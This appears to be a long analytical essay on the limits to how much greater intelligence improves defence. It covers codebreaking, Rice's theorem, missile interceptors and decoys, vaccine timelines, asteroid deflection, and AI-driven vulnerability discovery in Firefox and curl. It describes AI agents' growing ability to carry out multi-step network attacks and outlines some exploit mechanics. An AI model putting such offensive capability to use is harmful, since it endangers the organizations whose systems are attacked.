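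How much more intelligence could help with codebreaking depends partly on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Factoring is easy to check by multiplying the factors. A fast method for solving all such problems would break RSA and every other cipher for which an eavesdropper can tell when a guessed key is right. The one-time pad would survive, because an eavesdropper can't distinguish the right key from a wrong one that also gives a sensible message. If no such method exists, some problems will stay hard however intelligent the codebreaker, but factoring may not be one of them. Quanta Magazine still described P versus NP as open on December 3, 2026, so nobody knows the limit of codebreaking.

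### Programs that no general test can judge

No general method can answer some questions, such as whether a computer program will do harm, even with complete data and unlimited time. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

The proof that a perfect test for harm is impossible builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. Someone with a perfect test for harm could decide this for any program P. They would write a new program that runs P in isolation, where it can't affect anything, and deletes a hospital's records if P ever stops. The new program does harm exactly when P stops, so testing it for harm would reveal whether P stops, which contradicts Turing's result.

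Greater intelligence can't overcome this, but Rice's theorem only rules out a test that is right about every program. It may still be possible to prove that a particular program is safe. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finite memory, so in principle someone could follow a program through every possible state, but a single gigabyte has about 2 to the power of 8 billion states, which makes this infeasible in practice.

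A protective system can avoid the problem by admitting only programs it can check. It might accept only programs in which every loop has a fixed limit, so they are certain to stop. Or it might require each program's author to supply a mathematical proof of safety, which a simple checker can verify. Anything without a proof stays out, including many harmless programs. More intelligence would help by finding proofs for more of the programs people want to use, or by rewriting those programs to make them easier to check. The checker could stay simple, which is useful if upgrading a protective system is risky.

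This works only where the protector controls what runs. It could protect the computers in a power station, but it could not stop an attacker from running whatever program they choose on a private machine. The proof also covers only the harms written into the rules. A program that designs molecules might satisfy every rule about files and networks and still produce the recipe for a poison.

### Choosing what to observe

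The main objection to these ceilings is that most of them apply only to a fixed set of data. A more intelligent system could design better sensors, look in different places or ask for different records. The data-processing inequality allows for this, because it limits what anyone can learn from Y but not how informative Y can be.

The choice of questions can matter far more than the analysis of the answers. Suppose a system has to identify one person among 100 million by asking yes-or-no questions that always get a truthful answer. If each question halves the number of remaining candidates, 27 questions are enough. Asking about one person at a time takes about 50 million questions on average. Each answer carries at most one bit, so no strategy can guarantee success with 26 questions, but a system that chooses its questions badly can improve a great deal before it reaches that limit.

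Laboratories that monitor wastewater can use molecular probes to pick out the genetic material of chosen viruses before sequencing. Grimm and colleagues estimate that, for the most sensitive study, this would cut the yearly cost of detecting a virus like the one behind Covid-19 when 0.01 percent of people are infected from $2 million to about $69,000. But probes work only for the viruses they match, and may make an unexpected one harder to detect. Changing the source of the sample may avoid this problem. McLaren (2026) explains in *New preprint* that detection can depend less on whose waste a laboratory tests than on how much other microbes obscure the viruses. SecureBio Detection found that human viruses made up a much larger share of the sequencing reads in airplane wastewater than in city sewage, though this result is preliminary.

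The objection therefore defeats any argument that surveillance has saturated just because a system has learned all it can from its present data. The argument would have to show that no affordable and acceptable sensor could do better, which is harder to establish, and the answer will change as technology improves.

But a better design is useful only once someone has built the sensor and installed it. That takes money, materials and time, as it does for the instruments that find asteroids or distinguish missiles from decoys. It may also take permission, since people might refuse to let a protective system read their messages even if that would reveal every plot. Opponents can also adapt to a new detector. Some improvements don't have to wait for a more intelligent designer. SecureBio Detection already sees a way to cut the wastewater network's seven days to five, and thinks aggressive investment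 could eventually cut them to three.

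## How physical and logistical limits cap defense

After an alarm, a protective system might need interceptors, vaccines or spacecraft, which, like new sensors, take materials and time to produce. Even if the system identified the right response, it could fail because it had too few of them to carry it out.

In October 2024, Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposed that we think about intelligence as economists think about labor, land and capital. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring pilots doesn't help much once it has run out of planes. His "marginal returns to intelligence" are the same thing as dQ/dI. He then lists five factors that might hold results back when intelligence is very high:

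- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals run at a fixed pace, so a vaccine trial has to wait for the volunteers' immune systems to respond.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them. In the same way, nobody can deflect an asteroid that no telescope has seen.
- Intrinsic complexity. Chaos, for instance, limits how early even a very powerful AI could order an evacuation.
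- Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and governments are slow to change. A DNA supplier may refuse to screen its orders, and a hospital may take months to install a software fix.
- Physical laws. An interceptor that starts too far from a missile cannot reach it in time, however well somebody aims it.

### A model with a ceiling

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, put a similar idea into an equation. They separate intelligence from "effectors", the physical things that change the world, such as an arm or the shovel of an excavator. Intelligence makes effectors less wasteful. Once they waste nothing, more intelligence has nothing left to improve. If K is physical capacity and I is intelligence, output Y is

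Y = [τK^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here τ is the weight on physical capacity, between 0 and 1, and ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. With τ = 0.5 and ρ = −1, the equation becomes

Y = 1 / (0.5/I + 0.5/K)

Suppose K stays at 1. Output is 1 when I is 1, about 1.82 when I is 10 and 1.98 when I is 100. It never exceeds 2, because the term 0.5/K stays at 0.5 even as 0.5/I shrinks toward zero. At I = 100, unlimited further intelligence would add only 1 percent to output, whereas doubling K would raise it from 1.98 to 3.92.

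This ceiling exists only if K stays fixed and the inputs are *complements*, which in this equation means that ρ is below zero. If ρ is above zero, the inputs are *substitutes*, so more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and output grows without limit.

| Intelligence (with K = 1) | Complements, ρ = −1 | Weaker complements, ρ = −0.67 | Substitutes, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
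| 10 | 1.82 | 2.11 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 2.64 | 30.25 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 2.83 | No ceiling |

Kording and Marinescu use −0.67 as their baseline. They acknowledge that nobody has directly measured how well intelligence replaces physical capacity, so they borrowed a figure for how well labor and capital replace each other in American manufacturing. The ceiling is therefore an assumption, though a reasonable one.

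The ceiling's height is also very sensitive to ρ. If ρ were −0.11, the inputs would still be complements, but the ceiling would be about 500 rather than 2. Showing that a defense needs hardware as well as intelligence therefore shows that a ceiling exists, but not that it is close. To find out how close it is, we have to look at particular defenses.

### Missiles

Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss a simple model of missile defense from Washburn and Kress's book *Combat Modeling*. An attacker fires A missiles at a ship, and the defender fires D interceptors, dividing them evenly among the missiles. Each interceptor destroys its missile with probability P, and each missile that survives hits the ship with probability Q. The expected number of hits is

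E[S] = Q · A · (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose 10 missiles face 20 interceptors, P is 0.7, and every surviving missile hits, so Q is 1. Each missile faces two interceptors and survives both with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. On average 0.9 missiles get through, and the chance that at least one does is about 61 percent. Better guidance might raise P to 0.9. The average would fall to 0.1 missiles, and the chance of at least one hit to about 10 percent.

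The returns to intelligence look excellent so far, but the attacker can respond by launching more missiles. If both sides multiply their arsenals by ten and P stays at 0.7, nine missiles get through on average instead of 0.9. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could solve this by launching far more interceptors, because the interceptors would start to get in one another's way.

The formula also assumes that interceptors fail independently. If they share a design flaw, or all chase the same wrong object, a second shot adds nothing. In the example, if every failure were shared, three missiles would get through on average instead of 0.9.

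The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) explains why the main problem in defending a country against intercontinental missiles is telling warheads from decoys. A warhead flying from North Korea to the United States spends 20 to 30 minutes in space, where there is no air resistance, so a light balloon of metal-coated plastic follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon and release it among empty ones. Air resistance separates light objects from heavy ones only in the last minute of flight.

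If a balloon holding a warhead and an empty one give the same radar, infrared and visible readings, no reasoner can use those readings to tell them apart. Suppose each of the 10 missiles releases nine perfect decoys, making 100 objects for 20 interceptors. Even if every interceptor destroys its target, only one target in ten is a warhead, so on average eight of the ten warheads arrive. Raising P, the chance that an interceptor destroys its target, from 0.7 to 1 stops only 0.6 more warheads on average. Restoring two interceptors for each object would take 200 interceptors, and the current American model costs about $70 million each.

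The quality of North Korea's decoys is not publicly known. The American Physical Society thinks North Korea could probably build effective ones, because the physics is well known and engineers can test some types on the ground, out of sight. Imperfect decoys would cool or wobble slightly differently from warheads, and a more capable system might notice differences that today's software misses. A defender might also push the objects, perhaps with a laser, and see which moved least. That would require hardware in the right place, and the attacker could keep improving the decoys.

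The American Physical Society's study examined whether the United States could stop one North Korean missile, or ten fired in quick succession. The existing system has 44 interceptors and has destroyed its target in 11 of 20 tests since 1999. Test conditions favored the system. In every successful test, the organizers picked a time when the sun would light up the target, and any decoys they included were much brighter or dimmer than the warhead. In a real attack, operators would fire four or five interceptors at each object they could not rule out, so the whole stock would cover about ten objects. The study concluded that American capabilities were low and would probably stay low for 15 years. A far more capable designer might beat that forecast, but would still have to distinguish warheads from decoys in the vacuum of space, where light and heavy objects follow the same path.

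One way to avoid decoys is to hit the missile before it releases them, while its engines are still burning. North Korea's solid-fuel Hwasong-18 burns for only about 170 seconds, so interceptors have to start from nearby. Placing them in orbit gets around the problem of borders, but each one circles the Earth and spends most of its time somewhere else. The American Physical Society estimated how many would have to be in orbit for enough to be within reach at any moment:

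| Attack | With 30 seconds to decide | With no time to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One liquid-fuel missile | 500 | 400 |
| Ten liquid-fuel missiles | 5,500 | 4,000 |
| One solid-fuel missile | 3,600 | 1,600 |
| Ten solid-fuel missiles | 36,000 | 16,000 |

The study assumes that the defense can fire at a solid-fuel missile 45 seconds after launch at the earliest and must hit it by 165 seconds, which leaves the interceptor at most 120 seconds to fly. An interceptor that accelerates at 10 g to 4 km per second flies about 400 km in that time. If people take 30 seconds to decide whether to fire, it flies only about 280 km. It can then cover only about half the area, so the defense needs roughly twice as many interceptors.

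Against ten solid-fuel missiles, a system that could decide instantly would reduce the number of interceptors needed by 20,000, to 16,000. More intelligence would add little after that. It might cut a few seconds from the 15 that the study allows for calculating where to aim, but it could not make the missiles burn for longer, and most of the 16,000 interceptors would still have to be in orbit. People may also want to keep the 30 seconds of decision time, because firing automatically leaves no time to check whether the launch is real.

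Cost also favors the attacker. The American Physical Society estimated that one more North Korean missile would cost about $20 million and that matching it would cost the defender about a thousand times as much. That estimate used old launch prices, and commercial rockets now carry cargo to orbit for perhaps a tenth as much. Even if the defender's total were ten times too high, the defender would still pay a hundred times what the attacker pays.

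The United States is nonetheless trying to build such a defense, called Golden Dome. President Trump announced in May 2025 that it would cost $175 billion and be operational before the end of his term, according to Science News' *Trump's 'Golden Dome' plan has a major obstacle*. The plan has since become more modest. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that a first stage, due by 2028, will connect existing equipment to protect against surprise attacks on the country's leaders and attacks by states such as North Korea. Newer technology is to follow by 2035. The program's director expects to spend $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system meeting all of Trump's original aims would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years.

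Golden Dome's software is ahead of its hardware so far. The first large tests focused on software and on links between sensors and weapons (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). Twelve contractors had passed ground tests of parts for orbiting interceptors by August 2026, but flight tests do not start until 2027. The full constellation, which might need thousands of interceptors (Scoles, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, 2026), does not exist. Money is also a limit. In November 2026, Senate appropriators slashed a $17 billion request for the program in a draft bill (Lawrence, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, 2026). The program's deputy director said that work was continuing on funds already committed (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

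### Pandemics

Protecting people with a new vaccine takes time for design, testing, manufacture and delivery. More intelligence most obviously speeds up design, but during the Covid-19 pandemic design was already the shortest part by far. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on January 11, 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine design two days later.

| Stage of Moderna's vaccine | Dates in 2020 | Days |
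|---|---|---|
| Design | January 11 to 13 | 2 |
| First batch and preparation for trials | January 13 to March 16 | 63 |
| Human trials and review by American regulators | March 16 to December 18 | 277 |

If design had taken no time, Americans would have had this vaccine after 340 days instead of 342. Delivery then took so long that, even with several companies producing vaccines, most of 2021 had passed before half the world's people had received a first dose.

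This comparison understates the value of intelligence a little, because Moderna's two-day vaccine design relied on years of earlier research into related viruses. Researchers have looked for an HIV vaccine for about four decades without finding one that works well enough to use. For a pathogen like HIV, design is the limiting factor, and a much better designer could save many lives. The returns to intelligence are small only once somebody knows how to make the vaccine.

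Testing a vaccine takes time mainly because the body needs time to respond and infections take time to occur. Moderna's large trial gave volunteers two doses 28 days apart and began counting infections for its main result 14 days after the second. No volunteer could contribute to that result until 42 days after the first dose, regardless of who analyzed the data. The organizers then had to wait for people to catch the disease. If 15,000 volunteers receive a placebo and one in a thousand of them falls ill each week, a trial that needs 150 such cases takes ten weeks to collect them. Doubling the number of volunteers would cut that to five weeks, but greater intelligence can't reveal infections that haven't happened yet. Deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers would be faster, if society allowed it.

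Better vaccine design can also raise the limit on manufacturing. If the world's factories make a billion doses a month, making two doses for each of 8 billion people takes 16 months. Pfizer's Covid vaccine used 30 micrograms of RNA per dose, and Moderna's used 100. If RNA is the scarce ingredient, a vaccine that works at 30 micrograms instead of 100 makes the same supply go more than three times as far and cuts the 16 months to about five. Intelligence then makes up for limited factory capacity, at least until vials or people to give the injections run short.

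These delays matter because infections multiply in the meantime. If cases double every three days and nothing slows them, 100 cases become 1.6 million in 42 days. CEPI, an international fund for vaccine development, aims to have new vaccines ready within 100 days. An unchecked outbreak this fast would sweep through the world before then, so a vaccine would be useful only if something else slowed the spread first.

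That is a reason to favor the protective equipment and germicidal lamps that Esvelt recommends. People can design, test, make and install them before anyone knows which pathogen is coming. A protective system that had persuaded people to stockpile good masks could do better than a far more intelligent one that had no stockpile on the day of the alarm.

### Asteroids

Asteroids are in some ways the easiest of the three threats. They release no decoys, and their paths are usually predictable, so the main difficulty is finding them. The following figures are rough and follow NASA's estimates in the mid-2020s for asteroids that come near the Earth's orbit:

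| Diameter | Likely damage | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1 km | Worldwide | Over 95% |
| Over 140 m | A region or small country | About 45% |
| Over 50 m | A city | Under 10% |
| Over 20 m | Broken windows and injuries | Under 1% |

Better analysis can find some undiscovered asteroids in existing data. In 2022 the B612 Foundation's Asteroid Institute announced that new software had found about a hundred unknown asteroids, most of them harmless, by connecting faint dots in old telescope images. But no software could have found the object that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured about 1,500 people. It came from the direction of the Sun, where telescopes on the ground cannot look. NASA plans to launch an infrared space telescope, NEO Surveyor, partly to cover this gap, but it will need years to scan the sky once it is in orbit.

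How much warning deflection needs follows from simple mechanics. A push that makes an asteroid slightly faster also puts it on a slightly longer orbit, so it falls a little further behind schedule on every lap. If the push changes its speed by Δv, then after a time t of several orbits it is out of place by roughly

shift ≈ 3 × Δv × t

To make an asteroid headed for the center of the Earth narrowly miss, a deflection must shift it by at least the Earth's radius, about 6,400 km. Changing its velocity by 2.7 millimeters per second is enough 25 years before impact. The required change rises to 6.7 millimeters per second at ten years and 13.5 at five.

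NASA has tested asteroid deflection once. In September 2022 its DART spacecraft crashed into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 meters across that posed no danger, and changed its speed by about 2.7 millimeters per second. One such impact would save the Earth from a similar asteroid if it happened 25 years before the asteroid was due to hit. With five years left, it would take about five impacts. An asteroid twice as wide has eight times the mass, so it needs eight times the push.

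Building and flying the spacecraft also takes time. Suppose astronomers discover a dangerous asteroid of this size ten years before impact, engineers need four years to design and build the spacecraft, and the flight takes one year. That leaves five years for the asteroid to drift, so deflecting it would take five spacecraft like DART. If a more intelligent system did a year's worth of design in an afternoon, the asteroid would have six years to drift and about four spacecraft would be enough. Finding the asteroid 20 years earlier would help more, reducing the number to one.

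More intelligence adds little to defense against the largest asteroids because little danger is left. Astronomers have found almost all of them, and none of those they have found has a significant chance of hitting the Earth in the next century. Comets from the outer solar system are an exception, since they may give only months or a few years of warning. Missile defense may also be close to its ceiling, but because an attacker with good decoys would get most warheads through whatever the defender did.

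### Short-run and permanent ceilings

Amodei expects these limits to constrain intelligence heavily at first, but he thinks it will gradually "route around" most of them, with only a few, such as the laws of physics, remaining absolute. For example, researchers might develop laboratory tests to replace slow animal experiments, build instruments to collect missing data, or make clinical trials less bureaucratic.

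Amodei's main evidence comes from the history of biology. He estimates about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many could have come earlier. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes. Amodei thinks many more talented researchers could speed up such discoveries tenfold or more.

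The argument is a good one as far as discoveries go. RNA vaccines, one of Amodei's own examples, got around a bottleneck by helping to cut vaccine design to two days, but the other 340 days remained. Removing one limiting factor exposes the next, which more intelligence may do less to relieve.

The *short-run ceiling* is the best result anyone could reach with today's equipment, while the *permanent ceiling* is the best result possible with any equipment that could ever exist. In the simple version of Kording and Marinescu's model, the short-run ceiling is 2K, where K is physical capacity, so the two rise in proportion. They report that the capital stock used in the American economy grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1987 and 2024. At that rate, K and the ceiling would double in about 21 years. If AI-designed robots and factories raised the growth rate to 30 percent, both K and the ceiling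 would double in under three years.

Permanent limits on defense are hard to establish, because a law of physics usually rules out a method rather than a goal. No rocket can cross 1,000 km in the time a distant interceptor would have, but a laser beam can, and a treaty that removed the missiles would make interception unnecessary. However, a defense can use only what is available when the threat arrives, so a solution that takes twenty years to build won't help against an attack next year.

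A system that has reached a short-run ceiling therefore has a good reason to delay a risky upgrade, but not necessarily to rule one out forever. In the model with K = 1, a system that stops at I = 10 produces about 8 percent less than it would at I = 100. If people then build ten times as many telescopes, factories and interceptors, so that K = 10, a system that stays at I = 10 produces 45 percent less than it would at I = 100.

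## How a defender can close a finite set of openings

Repairing a flaw in a program once closes it to every attacker who might have used it, whereas a missile defender needs more interceptors whenever an attacker builds more missiles. A program also has a finite number of flaws. If a protective system found and repaired them all, more intelligence would not improve that defense, however capable the attackers became.

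### A model of software flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe turn this idea into a formula. They study *zero-day vulnerabilities*, software flaws that an attacker knows and the defender does not. Suppose a program has N flaws. A is the attacker's effort and D the defender's, each measured by the number of flaws the searcher can expect to find. The attacker finds min(N, A) of them, since nobody can find more flaws than there are. The defender misses a share (N − min(N, D))/N of all flaws, and on average the same share of those the attacker found. The expected number of zero-days is therefore

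E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

With 10 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Effort on each side | Expected zero-days | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

Growth on both sides helps the attacker up to an effort of 5. Two people searching a large program at random rarely find the same flaws, so the defender's repairs seldom affect the ones the attacker found. If the program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds ten, the attacker can still use 9.9 of its ten on average after the defender's repairs. As both sides improve further, the defender eventually finds nearly all the flaws, which leaves the attacker few to use.

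The last column matters if one break-in would be a catastrophe. At an effort of 9, the defender has repaired nine tenths of the flaws, but the attacker still has a 90 percent chance of knowing the one that remains, so nearly all the benefit comes from the final repair.

In the simple contest A/(A + D), an attacker can always make up for a stronger defense by growing stronger too. But when there are only ten flaws to find, an attacker with an effort of 1,000 finds no more of them than an attacker with an effort of 10. A defender who has repaired all ten can stop improving without falling behind.

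For simplicity, Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are independent, that nobody adds new flaws, and that discoveries rise in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. The last assumption favors the defender. If each unit of effort instead turns up a random flaw, which the searcher may already have found, the defender misses a share of about e^(−D/N), where D is the defender's effort and N is the number of flaws. With 10 flaws and equal effort, the attacker expects 2.3 zero-days at an effort of 10, 0.5 at 30 and 0.07 at 50. This number still rises and then falls as effort grows, but it never reaches zero.

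The assumption that attackers and defenders find flaws independently may underestimate the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that the flaws found by highly optimized tools might overlap more than those found by people working in their own ways. If attackers and defenders use similar AI models, a defender who searches first will remove many of the flaws that the attackers would have found.

The same pattern can appear outside software. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together guarantee that growth on both sides will favor attack first and defense later:

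- A defender who fully covers an opening makes it almost useless to the attacker.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every opening.
- With less investment, the attacker is likely to find at least one opening that the defender has covered poorly.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every opening, and does real harm if it succeeds at even one.

Missile defense probably fails the second condition because interceptors would interfere with one another. Software seems to meet all four conditions as long as people can find and repair flaws faster than they create new ones.

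### Firefox

The strongest support for this hope comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser. In early 2026 Mozilla began searching the browser's code with AI models from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in one release. Firefox 150, a later release, fixed 271 flaws found by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. Until recently, the best human researchers could find flaws that no automated tool could. An attacker could spend months of expert work finding one such flaw, while Mozilla had to protect the whole browser. Mozilla says Mythos can find every category of flaw that people can. If so, defenders can afford to search the whole browser as thoroughly as attackers used to search for a single flaw.

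As Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains, engineers tell a model that a certain part of the code contains a flaw and ask it to build a test that triggers the flaw. The test has to work when the system runs it, which filters out the plausible but false reports that made earlier AI searches impractical. Of the 271 flaws, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, meaning that ordinary actions such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Another 80 required unusual steps from the victim, and 11 were minor. One of the flaws Mozilla has described from this work had been in the code for 15 years, and another for 20.

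Mozilla fixed about 20 to 30 security flaws a month in 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Outsiders reported only 41 of the April flaws. The jump shows that better searching was very valuable, but not how many flaws remained. A first serious search would produce a jump whether the browser contained 500 old flaws or 50,000. A fall in the monthly count while the search continued at full strength would be evidence that the flaws were running out. Two weeks after announcing the 271 fixes, Mozilla acknowledged that it had not yet found all the hidden flaws.

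### curl

In May 2026 the developers of curl, a program and software library for transferring data, received a scan of their code by Mythos. curl has more than 20 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. The scan listed five "confirmed" security flaws, according to daniel.haxx.se's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. curl's security team accepted one, which was of low severity. Of the other four, three were shortcomings that the documentation already described and one was an ordinary bug.

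This could easily have looked like saturation. curl has only 176,000 lines of code, and people had already searched it for years with every kind of tool, including other AI systems. But its releases in 2026 contained many more security fixes:

| Release | Security fixes | Days since the previous release | Fixes per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 8 | 49 | 4.9 |
| June | 18 | 56 | 9.6 |
| September | 9 | 70 | 3.9 |
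| October | 24 | 42 | 17.1 |

Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, publishes these counts on daniel.haxx.se (2026). The last three releases account for 51 of the 239 security flaws that the project has fixed in almost thirty years. June's 18 fixes were a record at the time, according to daniel.haxx.se, and one repaired a flaw that had been in the code since March 2001, as SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports. The dip in September may partly reflect a break in July, when the exhausted maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports (Stenberg, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*).

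In early October, Stenberg announced fixes for 22 vulnerabilities in the next curl release (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). By release day there were 24 (Stenberg, 2026, *curl 8.23.0*), most of them found by people working with AI tools. The security company AISLE says its audit found 18, and Stenberg credits its engineers and their AI system with 35 published curl flaws in about a year (Stenberg, 2026, *A curl audit by Aisle*). Luna Tong of Anthropic found the most serious of the 24 with the company's new OSS Scanner (Stenberg, 2026, *A UAF turned RCE*), which leaves five from other sources.

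Most of the 24 flaws were probably old ones that earlier searches had missed. After the October release, Stenberg also repaired three older versions of curl with 55 patches, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*. If each patch repaired one flaw in one version, at least 19 of the 24 flaws were present in at least one older version, because 18 flaws in three versions would need at most 54 patches.

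One of those misses is well documented. On August 24, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its own system and submitted 29 reports, of which the curl team accepted six as low-severity flaws. This account comes from *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026), written on behalf of AISLE, which sells such audits. But Stenberg had published the empty result beforehand, and curl's own team decided which reports counted. A defender who stopped when one tool found nothing would have missed these flaws. AISLE attributes its results to the system built around the model, so the remedy may not have been a more intelligent model.

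A better way to estimate how many flaws remain is to compare independent searches, as biologists do to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws and another finds 30, including 12 of the first team's. The second team found 30 percent of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about 30 percent of all flaws. Its 30 flaws therefore suggest a total of about 100. Together the teams have found 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain. If both teams rely on similar models, however, their results will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

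In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner reported 45 more security flaws in curl. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, says the team confirmed five, all of low severity, and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. Serious flaws may be becoming rare, but the curl team had also raised its standard for what counts as a security flaw, and another tool might find something worse. A late-May estimate of 55 published curl flaws for 2026 had proved too low by September 18, when Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] September 18, 2026*, counted 45 published and at least 20 pending.

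### New flaws and slow repairs

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves out new flaws, although programmers add them all the time. It also leaves out the delay between finding a flaw and getting the repair onto people's computers. Suppose programmers add b flaws a month. Defenders find flaws at a rate d, so that an average flaw stays hidden for 1/d months, and repairs take another L months to reach users. The average flaw is then open for 1/d + L months, and the number open at any time settles at

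b(1/d + L)

The following figures assume 10 new flaws a month:

| Discovery rate d | Average time hidden | Open flaws with a one-month delay | Open flaws with a one-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 months | 30 | 22 |
| 5 | 6 days | 12 | 4 |
| 50 | 15 hours | 10.2 | 2.5 |
| Unlimited | None | 10 | 2.3 |

Raising the discovery rate from 0.5 to 5 cuts the number of open flaws from 30 to 12. At that point the search has saturated, even though the software is still unsafe. An unlimited discovery rate could close only two more flaws, while reducing the delay to a week would close eight.

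An old program also starts with a backlog. With 1,000 old flaws and a discovery rate of 0.5, defenders find about 500 a month at first and about 34 a month after half a year. The monthly count then settles at 10, the number of new flaws programmers add each month. Firefox's count should fall in roughly this way if Mozilla is right, but it won't reach zero unless people stop adding flaws. Mozilla worries that AI could add them faster by writing code too complicated for people to understand. If b rose tenfold, the number of open flaws would too.

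A better search can lengthen the wait for repairs. If 45 reports arrive each month and the maintainers can handle 30, the backlog grows by 15 a month and each new report waits longer than the last. curl has come close to this. In October, Stenberg (2026) described its maintainers as overloaded and announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that they would discuss less serious flaws in public so that more people could help. This gives attackers an earlier look at those flaws, but over 90 percent of recent reports were below high severity. Thirteen days after the November scan arrived, eleven of the bugs it had found were still unaddressed. A more capable AI could write better repairs, and at Firefox more than 100 people contributed code to the effort, but somebody still has to check that a repair doesn't break anything.

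The curl team took 29 days to publish a repair for the serious flaw that Tong found, even though they treated it as urgent. After a transfer ended, curl kept using memory it had already freed, and a malicious server could fill that memory with its own instructions. Tong reported the flaw on September 15, and the team confirmed it within hours. They shortened the release schedule by two weeks and published the repair on October 14. The wait was probably safe, because an attack would have needed so many things to go right that Stenberg thought it was unlikely to succeed.

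Publishing a repair doesn't install it. Thousands of Windows programs come with their own copy of curl, and only the maker of each program can safely replace it. When a large American power company asked Stenberg to update a copy on its machines, he had to refuse. Attackers can also find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new, so users who are slow to update may be in more danger after a repair is published than before.

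PHP, a programming language that runs perhaps 70 percent of websites, faced this delay in October 2026. Researchers who had audited it with AI models reported two critical flaws, and its developers released repairs on October 21, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. News of the flaws had leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, among others, temporarily restricted access to their sites. Five days after the release, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on decoy servers that a researcher had left unrepaired, but no mass attacks.

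Better analysis could have done little for a website owner during those days, because everyone already knew about the flaws. The owner needed to install the repair quickly and, until then, let fewer people reach the site. A protective system might do both faster than people can if its owners let it switch off services.

A month later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks by people using AI. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. For most organizations, then, security still depends mainly on taking known precautions. However, the agency can count only the attacks that somebody noticed, and an attacker with a valuable zero-day has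 good reason to stay hidden, so the finding is better evidence about common attacks than about the rare ones that might threaten a whole country.

### Attackers with more computing power

Attackers can still gain a great deal from better AI. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, published in March 2026 by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, tested AI models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), GPT-4o, from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8.

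The researchers also found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, and they saw no sign of leveling off. Progress grew with the logarithm of the budget, so each further gain of the same size required ten times as many tokens as the last. The next month, the institute reported that Mythos Preview, which later models have surpassed, had completed the entire attack in three of ten attempts.

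These results show that an attacker could become more capable by paying for more computing. They don't show how well such an attacker would do against a well-maintained network, because the designers put weaknesses into the simulated network and nobody was defending it. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, A rose while D stayed at zero. An attack with many steps also gives a defender many chances to stop it, because the attack fails if the defender blocks any step that the attacker can't get around.

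### New kinds of flaw

A much more intelligent attacker might find kinds of flaw that no defender has thought of, and N would then depend on who was looking. If a defender has repaired all ten flaws of the known kinds, and an attacker discovers a new kind with five examples in the same program, the attacker has five zero-days.

Mozilla doubts that this will happen. It has not seen AI find a flaw in Firefox that an elite human researcher could not have found. It also argues that people designed the browser in separate parts so that they could reason about it. Stenberg likewise wrote in May that AI tools had found new examples of familiar errors in curl, but no new kinds of error.

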